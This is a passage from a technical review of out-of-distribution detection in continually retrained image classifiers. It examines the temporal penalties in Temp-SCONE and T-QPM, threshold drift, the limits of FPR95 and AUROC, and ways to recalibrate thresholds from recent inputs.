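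The accuracy figures suggest the same thing. T-QPM's encoders are frozen and its class texts are fixed, so training cannot improve the labels it predicts. Yet on CLEAR100, its accuracy on JPEG-compressed images rises from 96.23% in period 0 to 99.15% in period 9, while DPM's rises from 91.62% to 93.20%. In seven of the ten periods, T-QPM classifies the compressed images more accurately than the originals, with the largest gap being 99.45% against 97.85%. Compression discards detail, so a frozen classifier should not benefit from it, though a model trained on compressed images might.

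The gains are also uneven. On blurred images from CLEAR10, DPM is more accurate than T-QPM in all ten periods, by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, although Naiknaware and Sekeh describe T-QPM as consistently more accurate on corrupted images.

The large effect of the temporal penalty is easier to understand if training did change more than two weights. A penalty on changes in coverage could alter a whole module in ways that also improve separation, but it could do this much less by adjusting only β and η. Naiknaware and Sekeh also tested fixed values of these weights on the same datasets. The best AUROC, with β at 1.0 or η at 0.5, was 96.32%, the same as T-QPM's average in the main results. Perhaps they reused the trained model's result as the best point in each test. If they instead used those fixed weights for the main results, the temporal penalty did not affect those results.

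The T-QPM paper also does not state which period the comparison without the penalty comes from. The penalty is zero in period 0, so removing it should affect only later periods. Results for each period, with and without the penalty, would test this. They would be most useful with the shares of familiar and unknown images that pass δ, because FPR95 and AUROC do not use δ, the threshold the penalty is meant to protect.

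## What the penalty and the usual metrics leave unchecked

A temporal penalty compares each period only with the one before it, and only on familiar inputs. The penalty can stay close to zero while the model makes more and more mistakes at its original threshold. The metrics in the Temp-SCONE and T-QPM papers would not reveal this.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a detector rejects 1% of familiar inputs in period 0, and this rate rises by half a percentage point in each later period. After nine steps, the length of the CLEAR stream, the rate is 5.5%. If the penalty applies only to changes of more than one percentage point between consecutive periods, as Temp-SCONE's tolerance allows, it stays at zero throughout.

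Removing the tolerance, as T-QPM does, helps only partly. Each half-point step then adds only 0.005 to the loss in its period, although the nine steps together add 0.045, the same as a single jump from 1% to 5.5%. Because T-QPM's clean–corrupted loss has a weight of 0.5, narrowing the average difference between those scores by 0.01 would offset a half-point step.

Temp-SCONE's adaptive weight can further reduce the penalty for gradual drift. If the weight is proportional to the drift, the total penalty for nine small steps is one-ninth of that for a single jump of the same total size.

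An anchored penalty compares every period with the first one instead:

|ATC(t) − ATC(0)| ≤ ε

In the example, the difference first exceeds one percentage point at the third step, when the detector rejects 2.5% of familiar inputs. The engineer needs to store only one number from the first period.

The drawback is that the first period's value may stop being the right target. In the four-year Android malware study described earlier, most of the extra rejections were correct, because the classifier had started to fail on new malware. In a case like that, an anchored penalty would push the detector to accept wrong predictions. A stricter anchor would store the first period's images and keep their scores fixed. That would preserve the detector's behaviour on photographs of old computers and cameras, which is of little use once those photographs disappear from the stream, and it could make newer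 ones harder to learn.

An anchor also makes any measurement error in the first period permanent. A reasonable compromise would be to limit both the change per period and the total change, for example to one point and three points respectively, and to reset the anchor when the early data stop being relevant.

The theorem that accompanies both methods does not rule out accumulated drift. Naiknaware and colleagues, and Naiknaware and Sekeh, prove a lower bound on how much classification error changes between two consecutive periods. A fall in confidence raises this bound. Steady confidence avoids that increase but puts no upper limit on the error. The confidence term also comes directly from one of the theorem's assumptions, which links changes in confidence to changes in the uncertainty of the true labels.

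### Unknown inputs above the threshold

Neither Temp-SCONE nor T-QPM includes unknown inputs in its temporal penalty. Temp-SCONE still pushes them towards rejection through SCONE's main objective, but T-QPM's stated objective has no equivalent.

In the earlier example with mean scores of 10 and 4, a threshold at the 1% quantile, like T-QPM's, lets through 25% of unknown inputs. A new kind of unknown input with a mean score of 6 would pass 63% of the time. The scores of familiar inputs would not have moved, so coverage would still be 99% and the penalty would be zero.

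The penalty is almost as small when the familiar scores rise too. If both means rise by 2, 63% of unknown inputs again pass, while the share of familiar inputs below the threshold falls from 1% to 0.04%. An upward shift can change this share by at most one percentage point, because the share cannot fall below zero, whereas a downward shift can change it by up to 99 points. T-QPM's penalty is therefore much better suited to preventing lost coverage than to preventing extra false positives, and anchoring it to the first period would not help. A threshold at the 5% quantile would make upward shifts easier to detect, since the same rise would then change the share by 4.6 points.

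### Noise in small batches

Naiknaware and Sekeh compute the share below the threshold on batches of 64 images. If the true share is 1%, its standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 64) ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 points. A batch contains 0.64 rejected images on average. About 53% of batches contain none and 34% contain one, so a simple count usually gives either 0% or 1.6%. Two batches from an unchanged stream differ by 1.2 points on average, more than twice the half-point drift in the first example.

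Their pseudocode does not specify how to measure the stored value from the previous period. If it came from a single batch, training would pull the model towards a partly random target, and these errors could build up across periods. Temp-SCONE should be less affected, because its pseudocode computes the temporal loss once per pass through the data, using the period's familiar and corrupted sets.

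Larger samples are the simplest remedy. Using all 3,300 labelled images from one period of the original CLEAR would reduce the standard error to 0.17 points, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 9,900. A running average over the last 50 batches covers 3,200 images and is almost as precise as the whole period, but it lags behind training because its older batches reflect an earlier state of the model.

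Soft counting helps only if the sigmoid is wide compared with the spread of the scores. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 2. With κ at 0.1, an image 0.5 above the threshold counts as less than 0.01, so the soft count is nearly the same as a simple count. With κ at 1, the soft share would be about 4% when the true share is 1%. Its standard error would still be about 1.2 points, but a small shift in the scores would move the soft share more than twice as far, making drift easier to distinguish from noise. However, the soft share would no longer measure the share of images that the detector rejects.

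The threshold is also subject to sampling noise. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave between 2.4% and 8.6% across 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if the 200 examples were the ones used for calibration.

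A similar problem may affect *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), where false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10% across classifiers. Each threshold was the 97th percentile of results from only 50 unshifted streams. The paper does not test whether this small sample explains the range, but with 50 streams the standard error of a 3% false-alarm rate is about 2.4 percentage points.

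### After an abrupt change

Suppose a detector rejects 1% of familiar inputs, and a new camera raises that share to 12%. T-QPM's penalty pushes the share back towards 1%, which is reasonable if the classifier still labels the new photographs correctly. But if training reduces the share only to 8%, then 8% becomes the reference for the next period. The penalty would then discourage a return to 1%, because it would be 0.07 at 1% and zero at 8%.

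Temp-SCONE's one-sided penalty avoids this problem if it measures the share of images above the cut-off, because it does not penalise a recovery in that share. Its adaptive weight has a different weakness, which is that it is largest after the biggest jumps, when the previous period is least useful for comparison. The label problems in Temp-SCONE's abrupt test make the effects of this weakness hard to measure.

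An anchored penalty would at least allow a return to 1%. Another option is to switch the penalty off for one period when the change is much larger than sampling noise could explain, then choose a new threshold and a new reference value. This requires telling a real jump from noise, and a batch of 64 is usually too small for that.

### What FPR95 and AUROC can show

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but FPR95 uses a new one in each period, which moves with that period's scores for familiar inputs. Naiknaware and Sekeh call both metrics "threshold-independent".

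Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise benchmarks for often setting a different threshold for each collection of unknown images, when a deployed detector needs one threshold for everything. To show the effect, they tested ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

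| How they chose the threshold | Familiar images rejected | House numbers accepted | Tiny ImageNet images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| To balance the two errors on house numbers | 18.5% | 18.5% | Not applicable |
| To accept 95% of familiar images | 5.0% | 50.9% | 4.3% |
| To balance the two errors on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 17.0% | 0.5% |

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold without looking at the unknown images in the final test, and using it for every collection. FPR95, as Temp-SCONE and T-QPM define it, meets this standard within a single period because its threshold depends only on familiar images. But the threshold changes with each period, so FPR95 does not meet the standard across periods.

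They also point out that AUROC does not measure the size of the gap between the two groups of scores. If every familiar image scores higher than every unknown one, AUROC is 100% whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. A fixed threshold can tolerate some drift in the first case but almost none in the second. Their proposed metric, AUTC, averages both error rates over all thresholds, so it improves as the gap widens. However, it requires scores between 0 and 1, so an energy score would need rescaling. Rescaling it separately in each period could remove the drift that the test is meant to measure.

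T-QPM's results on CLEAR100 and COCO illustrate how much FPR95 and AUROC leave undetermined. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC values imply an FPR95 of 13.7% in period 0 and 22.2% in period 9. The reported values are 13.64% and 20.50%, so the assumption fits fairly well. With the threshold at the 1% quantile, the detector would accept 34% of unknown images in period 0. The table gives three possibilities for period 9 at the same threshold.

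| Familiar scores in period 9, compared with period 0 | Familiar images rejected | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 47% |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.04% | 82% |
| One standard deviation lower | 9% | 14% |

The gap between the two groups is the same in every row, so FPR95 and AUROC are the same too. The temporal penalty would discourage the last row but hardly affect the middle one, where the false positives are worst.

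The published T-QPM tables therefore report separation over time, subject to the earlier doubts about captions. They do not show whether decisions at the original threshold stay stable, and neither do the Temp-SCONE results, which consist of FPR95 and classification accuracy.

### A direct test

A test of stable decisions would have four steps:

1. In the first period, set the threshold on familiar images held back from training, and then leave it unchanged.
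2. In every period, use that threshold to measure coverage on clean and covariate-shifted familiar images, and false positives on unknown images.
3. Repeat the measurements with a threshold reset on held-back familiar images from the current period.
4. Run the whole test several times, with and without the temporal penalty.

Calibrating on held-out images matters because a model can give its training images unusually good scores. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured the effect of calibrating on training data across 96 settings with image, text and document data. Thresholds meant to reject 10% of familiar inputs actually rejected 19.4% on average, compared with 10.0% when calibrated on held-out test data. T-QPM sets its threshold on training images. Its frozen encoders should limit the problem, but its class prototypes come from those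 same images.

At least one collection of unknown images should stay the same in every period, so that a rise in false positives reflects a change in the detector. A second collection could change over time to represent new kinds of unknown input. Results should include sample sizes and the worst period as well as the average, because a detector with 99% coverage in nine periods and 80% in the tenth averages 97.1%.

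The difference in error between the fixed and reset thresholds is the part caused by a misplaced threshold rather than by lost separation. The most useful comparison is between a model trained with the penalty and tested at its fixed threshold, and one trained without the penalty and tested at a reset threshold. If the second does as well, recalibration is the simpler choice. Recalibration would need no extra labels, because both Temp-SCONE and T-QPM already receive labelled familiar images in every period.

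### Studies that report results at an earlier threshold

Some recent studies in other fields have run parts of this test. Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, identified ships from small hardware differences in their radio signals and tried to reject unknown transmitters. They trained a network on one recording session, froze it, and tested it on signals recorded at least ten days later. In tests using 50 signals at a time, the original threshold would have rejected known ships 20.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

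They then reset the threshold using the first quarter of the later signals from known ships. After the reset, the detector rejected known ships 5.3% of the time and accepted unknown ones 11.2% of the time. The reset would not have changed the AUROC, which was 0.956. In *SpecGuard* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, a change in prompt type likewise disrupted the threshold more than the separation between classes.

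Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, tested detectors for faulty particle-physics data in time order. Wang set each threshold using only earlier data, aiming for 1% false alarms on the data that followed, and calls this "the only operating condition that matters in practice". A learned classifier with its threshold set this way found 43% of the short blocks of data that contained simulated defects, at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. The classifier compares each block with the rest of the same run, which removes most of the differences between runs, so its scores on normal data change little over time. Wang separately reports detection rates at a threshold reset on the test data.

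*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tracks the combined rate of both kinds of error at many possible thresholds as a stream changes. However, its experiment changes only the proportion of outliers. The familiar inputs and the outliers each keep the same distribution, so the test does not include the drift in scores that a temporal penalty is meant to control. A combined rate can also stay level while one kind of error rises and the other falls.

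None of these studies trains a model with a temporal penalty, and the Temp-SCONE and T-QPM papers do not report coverage or false positives at a threshold set in the first period. Reporting coverage would take little extra work for T-QPM, because its training procedure already estimates the share of familiar images below the threshold in every period.

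## What stability costs in accuracy on current data

A temporal penalty adds a second term to the training objective. The classification loss depends on how well the model fits the current period's labels, while the penalty depends on how far the model's confidence or coverage has moved since the last period. When lowering one raises the other, training balances the two, and the model fits the current data less closely than it could. How much worse the fit is depends on how much the data have changed, how many labelled examples each period brings, and how much weight the penalty has.

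### When familiar inputs become harder

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 0.90. A cheaper camera then makes the photographs blurrier, and the classifier can now reach at most 80% accuracy. Its average confidence should fall to 0.80 to match, but the AC version of Temp-SCONE, which tracks average confidence, penalises that fall.

A simple case shows how strongly a penalty can hold confidence up. With two classes and the same confidence p for every photograph, the average classification loss at 80% accuracy is

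−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.80. We then add a penalty of w × (0.90 − p) whenever confidence is below 0.90. The table gives the confidence that minimises the total loss, using fixed weights for simplicity (Temp-SCONE's weight adapts to the drift).

| Weight w | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.835 | 3.5 points | 0.505 |
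| 0.5 | 0.860 | 6.0 points | 0.514 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 9.4 points | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 10 points | 0.545 |

At any weight above about 1.1, confidence does not fall. The labels stay the same throughout this example, so accuracy is always 80%, but the penalty worsens the match between confidence and accuracy.

That mismatch can also harm detection. A network can most easily keep its confidence high by enlarging its logits, and in the earlier elephant example, larger logits were enough to push an unknown image's score over a fixed threshold.

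The penalty lowers accuracy if it slows learning. A network that relied on fine texture in the sharp photographs may need to rely on shape in the blurry ones, and its confidence may dip during the change. A strong penalty discourages this dip, so the network may keep using texture.

### When the previous period helps

Staying close to the past can also improve accuracy, because each period's data are a limited and noisy sample. Suppose training has to find the best position for a boundary between two classes. Each period's labelled data give an estimate with standard error s, and the true position moves by d between periods. The new estimate alone has a mean squared error of s². Averaging it with the previous period's estimate gives

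s²/2 + d²/4

The average is better whenever the drift d is less than about 1.4 times the standard error s. With no drift, averaging halves the squared error. With drift of three standard errors, it makes the squared error 2.75 times as large. Collecting four times as many labels per period would halve s, so averaging that used to reduce the error might then increase it.

CLEAR looks like a favourable case for Temp-SCONE's penalty because drift is mild and each period has only 300 labelled images per class. But SCONE already starts each period from the previous period's model, so the penalty has to improve on that, and it restricts only two averages, not the whole network.

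Naiknaware and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains SCONE's early lead on CLEAR. The lead is on test images, so if they are right, SCONE must be specialising in how the first period's photographs look, not just memorising its training images. Testing both models on the next period's photographs would help to check this, because a lead that came from specialisation should shrink or disappear.

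The printed penalty is also poorly suited to preventing overfitting. Overfitting usually makes a network more confident, and the AC version does not penalise rising confidence on clean images. Only the part of the penalty that limits rising confidence on corrupted images could counteract overfitting.

### T-QPM at different penalty strengths

Naiknaware and Sekeh tested five weights for T-QPM's temporal penalty in period 2, with CLEAR100 as the familiar data and COCO as the unknown data. The table also includes their result without the penalty, which comes from a separate experiment. Their full model has identical figures in both experiments, so the result without the penalty is probably from period 2 too.

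| Penalty weight | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalty removed) | 24.92% | 95.71% |
| 0.25 | 21.30% | 94.90% |
| 0.5 | 14.70% | 96.40% |
| 1 | 10.28% | 97.81% |
| 2 | 11.90% | 97.20% |
| 5 | 19.60% | 95.10% |

FPR95 is lowest at a penalty weight of 1 and nearly twice as high at 5. This would make sense if a moderate penalty steadies the detector and a strong one blocks useful changes. The range of good weights is narrow, since reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 raises FPR95 by more than 40%. Naiknaware and Sekeh instead describe a broad plateau, with worse results only at extreme values.

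AUROC is lower at penalty weights of 0.25 and 5 than with no penalty, so a badly chosen weight may reduce overall separation even while FPR95 improves.

The sweep's best FPR95 differs from T-QPM's main results by 7.1 points, which is more than any difference between the results at weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. As with the caption weight, Naiknaware and Sekeh may have chosen this weight using the test's unknown images, but an engineer would have to choose one without knowing which unknown inputs will arrive.

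All of these figures measure detection, and the sweep does not include accuracy. Adding it would have little point for T-QPM as described, because the two trained weights do not affect the predicted labels. Accuracy would stay constant across the sweep, and the only trade-off would be between stable coverage and separation.

However, the accuracies on both compressed and clean images cast doubt on that description. On clean CLEAR100 images in period 0, T-QPM's accuracy is 96.57% in the blur experiment and 97.08% in the JPEG compression experiment, although the predicted labels should be the same in both. If training did change something besides the two weights, the penalty might affect accuracy too.

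Neither paper plots accuracy against stability. The Temp-SCONE experiments provide at most two points on such a curve, one for Temp-SCONE and one for SCONE, which is the same method with a penalty weight of zero. A full curve would need repeated runs at several penalty weights on the same stream, comparing accuracy on clean and shifted images with the change in coverage at the original threshold.

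### The conflict between detection and covariate shift

Accuracy can fall even without a temporal penalty. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that training a network to detect unknown classes tends to make it worse at classifying covariate-shifted inputs. All six such methods they tested, including WOODS and SCONE, were less accurate than an ordinary classifier on shifted images, and some lost about 15% in accuracy under even slight noise.

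Their explanation begins with detectors that use maximum softmax probability. Outlier Exposure trains these detectors to spread probability evenly over the classes when the input is unknown. If a snowy car looks enough like an unknown input, the network will spread its probability evenly there as well, although "car" is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues express this as a lower bound:

loss on shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 × average of √(L − log K) − 2d

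The loss on the left is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy). K is the number of classes, and L is the Outlier Exposure loss on an unknown input, which reaches its minimum of log K when the network gives all classes equal probability. C is a constant that depends on the data and the type of network, but not on the network's parameters. The last term, d, measures how differently networks of this type can behave on shifted and unknown inputs.

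If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each on every unknown input, the middle term is about 1.92. If training flattens those probabilities to 0.19 for the first class and 0.09 for each of the others, the term shrinks to about 0.25. The lower bound on the loss for shifted inputs therefore rises by about 1.7, provided that it was already above zero.

The proof has three steps. A low Outlier Exposure loss means that predictions on unknown inputs are close to uniform. If d is small, predictions on shifted inputs must be close to uniform too. But the correct labels for shifted inputs are not uniform, so such predictions have a high loss.

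A network can have a high loss and still choose the right label. If it gives the snowy car a probability of 0.19 for "car" and 0.09 for each other class, it labels the car correctly, but its loss is 1.66, compared with 0.09 if the probability for "car" were 0.91. The theorem is therefore about lost confidence, and the evidence for lost accuracy comes from the experiments.

The result also depends heavily on d, which is calculated by comparing pairs of networks. For each pair, the difference between their predicted probabilities on unknown inputs is subtracted from the difference on shifted inputs, and d is the largest value over all pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because unknown inputs are so varied that some will resemble familiar ones. That is reasonable for a truck of an unknown type. But a flexible network can easily tell noisy photographs of animals from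 house numbers, so two networks could agree on every house number and disagree on most of the animals. Then d would be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound may not be useful.

For the same reason, the conflict is not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, which uses separate kinds of uncertainty to reject unknown classes and to handle covariate shift, and they report leading detection results with no loss of accuracy on shifted images. Bai and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the conflict can be avoided, since SCONE beat an ordinary classifier on noisy images when its wild mixture contained many of them. SCONE's poorer result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison may reflect different training data.

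### Temp-SCONE's theorem

Naiknaware and colleagues build their theorem on this bound, by taking a lower bound on the later period's loss and subtracting an upper bound on the earlier one's. In simplified form, the result is

loss(t+1) − loss(t) ≥ R + Conf(t) − Conf(t+1)

Conf is the model's maximum confidence. R contains everything else, including the detection losses in both periods, the distances between shifted and unknown inputs, and a measure of how sensitive the predictions are to the network's parameters.

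Suppose R is −0.5. The loss can then fall by at most 0.4 if confidence falls by 0.1, and by at most 0.5 if confidence stays level, but in either case it can rise by any amount. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss will stay low, although Naiknaware and Sekeh say that their experiments validate its guarantees.

The assumption behind the confidence term, the theorem's third, is

H(t+1) − H(t) ≥ Z + Conf(t) − Conf(t+1)

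H is the average entropy of the correct label given the image. It is high when the label is uncertain from the image, and blurry photographs can raise it. The assumption requires only that the inequality hold for some constant Z, and such a constant exists for any two periods.

If H rises by 0.3 while the model's confidence falls by 0.1, the largest valid Z is 0.2, and Z and the confidence term together add 0.3 to the bound. If a penalty keeps confidence constant, the largest valid Z becomes 0.3, and the total is still 0.3. The confidence term therefore affects the bound only if something else fixes Z in advance, and the theorem does not specify what that would be.

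Conf also has two definitions: in the theorem it is the model's confidence, but in a supporting lemma it is the probability of the most likely correct label. The assumption makes sense under the lemma's definition, because images with less certain labels have higher entropy. But that probability is a property of the images, so training with a penalty cannot change it, even if the penalty enlarges the logits and so changes the model's confidence.

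A useful theorem would set an upper limit on how much loss can rise while confidence stays steady. It would need assumptions about how images relate to labels, because Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate error from unlabelled data under every kind of change. It would also need to cover the detectors in use, since the existing theorem is for maximum softmax probability, whereas Temp-SCONE uses energy and T-QPM combines four scores.

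### An optimiser aimed at future false positives

Sekeh, a co-author of both methods, has since proposed looking forward in time instead of back. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (Sekeh and Zhang, 2026) first splits the change in loss between two periods into an environment change and a model change. The environment change is the old model's loss on the new data minus its loss on the old data. The model change is the updated model's loss on the new data minus the old model's loss on the same data.

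For example, a model has a loss of 0.30 on period 3's data. On period 4's data, its loss is 0.42 before retraining and 0.35 after. The environment change is +0.12 and the model change is −0.07, for a total of +0.05. An engineer can measure both changes by testing the old model on new labelled data before updating it. In the cheaper-camera example, the blur causes an environment change, and a temporal penalty can affect only the model change that follows.

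Sekeh and Zhang's optimiser adds a correction to each ordinary training step:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the loss) + η_RL × (gradient of V)

V is a value function, as in reinforcement learning. It is a small network that learns to estimate future reward, which is higher when the false positive rate is lower. V takes six numbers: the average and variance of the energy for familiar inputs and for apparently unknown ones, the estimated false positive rate, and accuracy. The correction moves the model towards parameters for which V predicts fewer false positives in later periods.

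The false positive estimate has a serious weakness because the algorithm has no labels for unknown inputs and treats wild inputs with energy above the threshold as unknown. The detector already rejects these inputs, so a simple count of false positives among them would be zero. The group includes rejected photographs of snowy cars but not the deer that the detector wrongly accepts. The correction pushes the energy of the car photographs further above the threshold, which could reduce acceptance of covariate-shifted inputs without fixing the actual false positives.

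The theory compares the optimiser with ordinary gradient descent. Sekeh and Zhang call one of its main assumptions gradient conflict and describe it as a tension between accuracy and detection. But the formula requires the gradients of the loss on shifted inputs and the energy of unknown inputs to point in broadly opposite directions, so a change that raises the energy lowers the loss, and the two goals agree. If the sign were reversed to match the description, the correction would increase the loss on shifted inputs.

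Raising the energy of an out-of-distribution input can make in-distribution inputs easier or harder to recognise. Suppose a network with two classes, car and truck, represents a deer and a snowy car by similar internal features. If the network classifies the deer as a truck, raising the deer's energy mainly lowers the truck logit, which makes the snowy car easier to recognise. If it classifies the deer as a car, the same change lowers the car logit and makes the snowy car harder to recognise. Sekeh and Zhang give a condition under which their assumption is supposed to hold for a simple transformer, but the condition describes the harmful case and implies the opposite.

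They also assume that the unknown inputs and the model's loss both drift slowly. The change allowed per period is proportional to η_RL, the size of the correction. Switching from one collection of unknown images to an unrelated one, as in Temp-SCONE's abrupt test, would break this assumption.

Under these assumptions, the advantage over gradient descent after period t includes a gain proportional to t + 1 and a possible error proportional to t². If the gain were 0.01 × (t + 1) and the error 0.001 × t², the guaranteed advantage would peak at 0.035 in period 5 and disappear by period 11. The optimiser might still have an advantage after that, but the theorem would no longer guarantee one. Sekeh and Zhang expect the largest advantage in the early and middle periods.

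A smaller correction would not extend the guarantee, because the gain and the t² error are both proportional to η_RL. Both also depend on how far the correction can move the parameters, and with the constants in the proof, the possible error reaches the largest possible gain by the third period at the latest. A sharper proof might extend the guarantee, perhaps by using the slow-drift assumption to limit the accumulated error.

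The claim about false positives has a separate gap, because lowering the upper limit on the false positive rate doesn't necessarily lower the rate itself. Sekeh and Zhang assume that the average energy of unknown inputs sets this limit, and they show that their optimiser raises that energy, which lowers the limit. If the limit fell from 30% to 25%, the actual rate could still be 15% for gradient descent and 24% for the new optimiser.

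The method also replaces the fixed threshold with one that the algorithm resets at the start of each period to a fixed percentile of the energies of familiar inputs. An equal rise in the energies of familiar and unknown inputs would therefore bring no lasting reduction in false positives.

Sekeh and Zhang report no experiments, so how much accuracy the correction costs in practice is unknown. Their theory does offer a way to think about that cost. If gradient descent has reached a minimum of the current loss, moving the parameters a distance D away raises the loss by at most about

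½ × λ × D²

where λ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. With λ = 10, a move of 0.1 costs at most 0.05 and a move of 0.2 at most 0.2. The same reasoning applies to a temporal penalty. Near the minimum, the cost on current data grows with the square of the distance, while any gain in stability grows roughly in proportion to it, so a weak penalty may be worth having where a strong one is not. This holds only near a minimum, and a network that trains for a few passes on each period may not get there.

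## Moving the threshold or the score without human labels

A temporal penalty is meant to keep the scores stable so that an old threshold still fits. One can instead let the scores move and then adjust the threshold, or adjust the score itself while the system runs. Neither approach changes the training objective, so neither makes the classifier fit the current data less closely.

Recalibration is straightforward in periods when labelled familiar images arrive. It is harder between those deliveries, when the only recent data are the system's unlabelled inputs.

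### Recomputing the percentile from recent inputs

The simplest method sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the scores of recent inputs, say the last 1,000. Like any recalibration, this corrects a shift that all scores share, but it cannot restore lost separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

This works only if every input in the window is familiar. Unknown inputs have low scores, so they fill the bottom 5% and lower the percentile. The table uses the earlier example, with mean scores of 10 for familiar inputs and 4 for unknown ones, and no drift.

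| Unknown share of the window | Threshold | Familiar inputs rejected | Unknown inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.71 | 5% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 6.53 | 4.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.49 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10% | 3.94 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 20% | 2.65 | 0.01% | 75% |

A better score would not help much in the last row, because the threshold always rejects 5% of the window. If 20% of the inputs in the window are unknown, at least three-quarters of them pass.

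Keeping only the inputs that the detector accepted causes the opposite error. The window then lacks the lowest familiar scores, so its 5th percentile is too high, and the next window lacks even more of them. With no drift and no unknown inputs, the share of familiar inputs rejected would rise from 5% to 9.75% after one update, 14.3% after two and 43% after ten.

Balachandran instead estimates how much of the window is unknown. The method compares each new score with a stored set of familiar scores and computes a p-value, roughly the share of stored scores that are at least as low. Without drift, half of all familiar inputs have p-values above 0.5, while unknown inputs rarely do. If 450 of 1,000 inputs have p-values above 0.5, about 900 are familiar and the estimated unknown share is 10%. Balachandran adds a margin for sampling error. With the formula's error parameter at 0.05, the margin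 is 8.6 percentage points, so the upper estimate is 18.6%.

An upper estimate of the unknown share is enough to limit how many familiar inputs are rejected. If familiar inputs make up at least 81.4% of the window, a threshold that rejects 4.07% of the window cannot reject more than 5% of them. But the estimate does little to keep unknown inputs from passing. If the true unknown share is 10%, at least 59% of the unknown inputs pass.

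Drift also distorts the estimate of the unknown share. If familiar scores fall by 2, only 16% of familiar inputs have p-values above 0.5, and the formula puts the unknown share at 68% when it is zero. Balachandran proves that no method can distinguish drift from contamination using only unlabelled data. A cluster of low scores could come from deer or from cars in the first snow of winter, and each needs a different response.

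Some systems fix the alert rate instead. *EcoDefender* (2025), an anomaly detector for the gateways of connected devices, adjusts its threshold without labels, using percentiles of recent scores and a fixed alert rate. This suits a team that can check only a limited number of alerts a day. But if the rate is fixed at 2% of traffic and attacks grow to 10% of it, the detector misses at least 80% of the attacks.

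Moving the threshold also removes a warning sign of drift. The anomaly detector in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) has a fixed threshold that should give about one false alarm every three hours in normal conditions, so a gradual rise in alarms indicates that the system has drifted. Engineers can keep this signal by running the old threshold alongside the new one, purely as a monitor.

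### Window length and averaging

Even a clean window has to be the right length, because a short one gives a noisy percentile and a long one includes outdated scores. Suppose scores for familiar inputs fall steadily by 1 point over 10,000 inputs, and the target is still to reject 5%.

| Window length | Standard error of the rejection rate | Rejection rate caused by the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 5.0% |
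| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 7.9% |

The middle option is best here, but faster drift would favour a shorter window. After scores suddenly fall by 2 points, every window gives the wrong threshold for a while. The rejection rate jumps to 26%, drops to about 9% once new scores fill half the window, and returns to 5% only when the last old score has left it.

Exponential averaging gets a similar effect without storing a long window:

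new threshold = a × old threshold + (1 − a) × percentile of the newest batch

With a = 0.9, an old threshold of 6.71 and new batches whose 5th percentile is 4.71, the threshold moves to 6.51, then 6.33, then 6.17. It takes about seven batches to get halfway to 4.71. In return, the threshold is much less noisy. With batches of 100, it is about as steady as one computed from a window of 1,900 inputs.

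This method also uses smoothing, but it smooths the threshold, so the model can still learn whatever the current data require. The engineer can also change a at any time without retraining. Averaging limits the damage from one odd batch, because each batch counts for only a tenth of the result. It does not protect against steady contamination, which eventually leads to the same thresholds as in the first table.

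Retraining needs separate treatment because it can suddenly change the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, multiplying every logit by 1.5 moved the correct threshold from 5.2 to about 7.8. One step of averaging would raise the threshold only to 5.46, so the elephant photograph, which now scores 6.0, would pass. It is better to store recent photographs instead of recent scores, score them again with the new model, and restart the average from the new scores.

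### Using known classes as practice unknowns

A percentile of familiar scores takes no account of where unknown inputs fall. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez get that information from the known classes. Instead of fixing each class's threshold one standard deviation below its mean score, as SHELS does, they choose the number of standard deviations, η, from the data:

1. Leave out one known class, train a model on the others, and find the η that best separates them from the missing class.
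2. Repeat this for every known class and average the results.
3. When the detector later finds a new class, obtain a training set for it, work out which η would have been best, and average that with the current value.

If η is 1.56 and the best value for the new class would have been 1.20, the next η is 1.38. The last step is therefore exponential averaging with a = 0.5, applied once per class.

On handwritten digits, they compared this with ordinary SHELS over ten runs, choosing η to maximise the geometric mean of the two accuracies below. (These runs are separate from the ones described earlier.)

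| Known digits | Known digits accepted and labelled correctly, SHELS → new method | Unknown digits detected, SHELS → new method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.9% → 92.8% | 96.8% → 90.8% |
| 6 | 80.0% → 86.3% | 56.6% → 67.8% |
| 7 | 70.9% → 73.5% | 28.1% → 39.4% |

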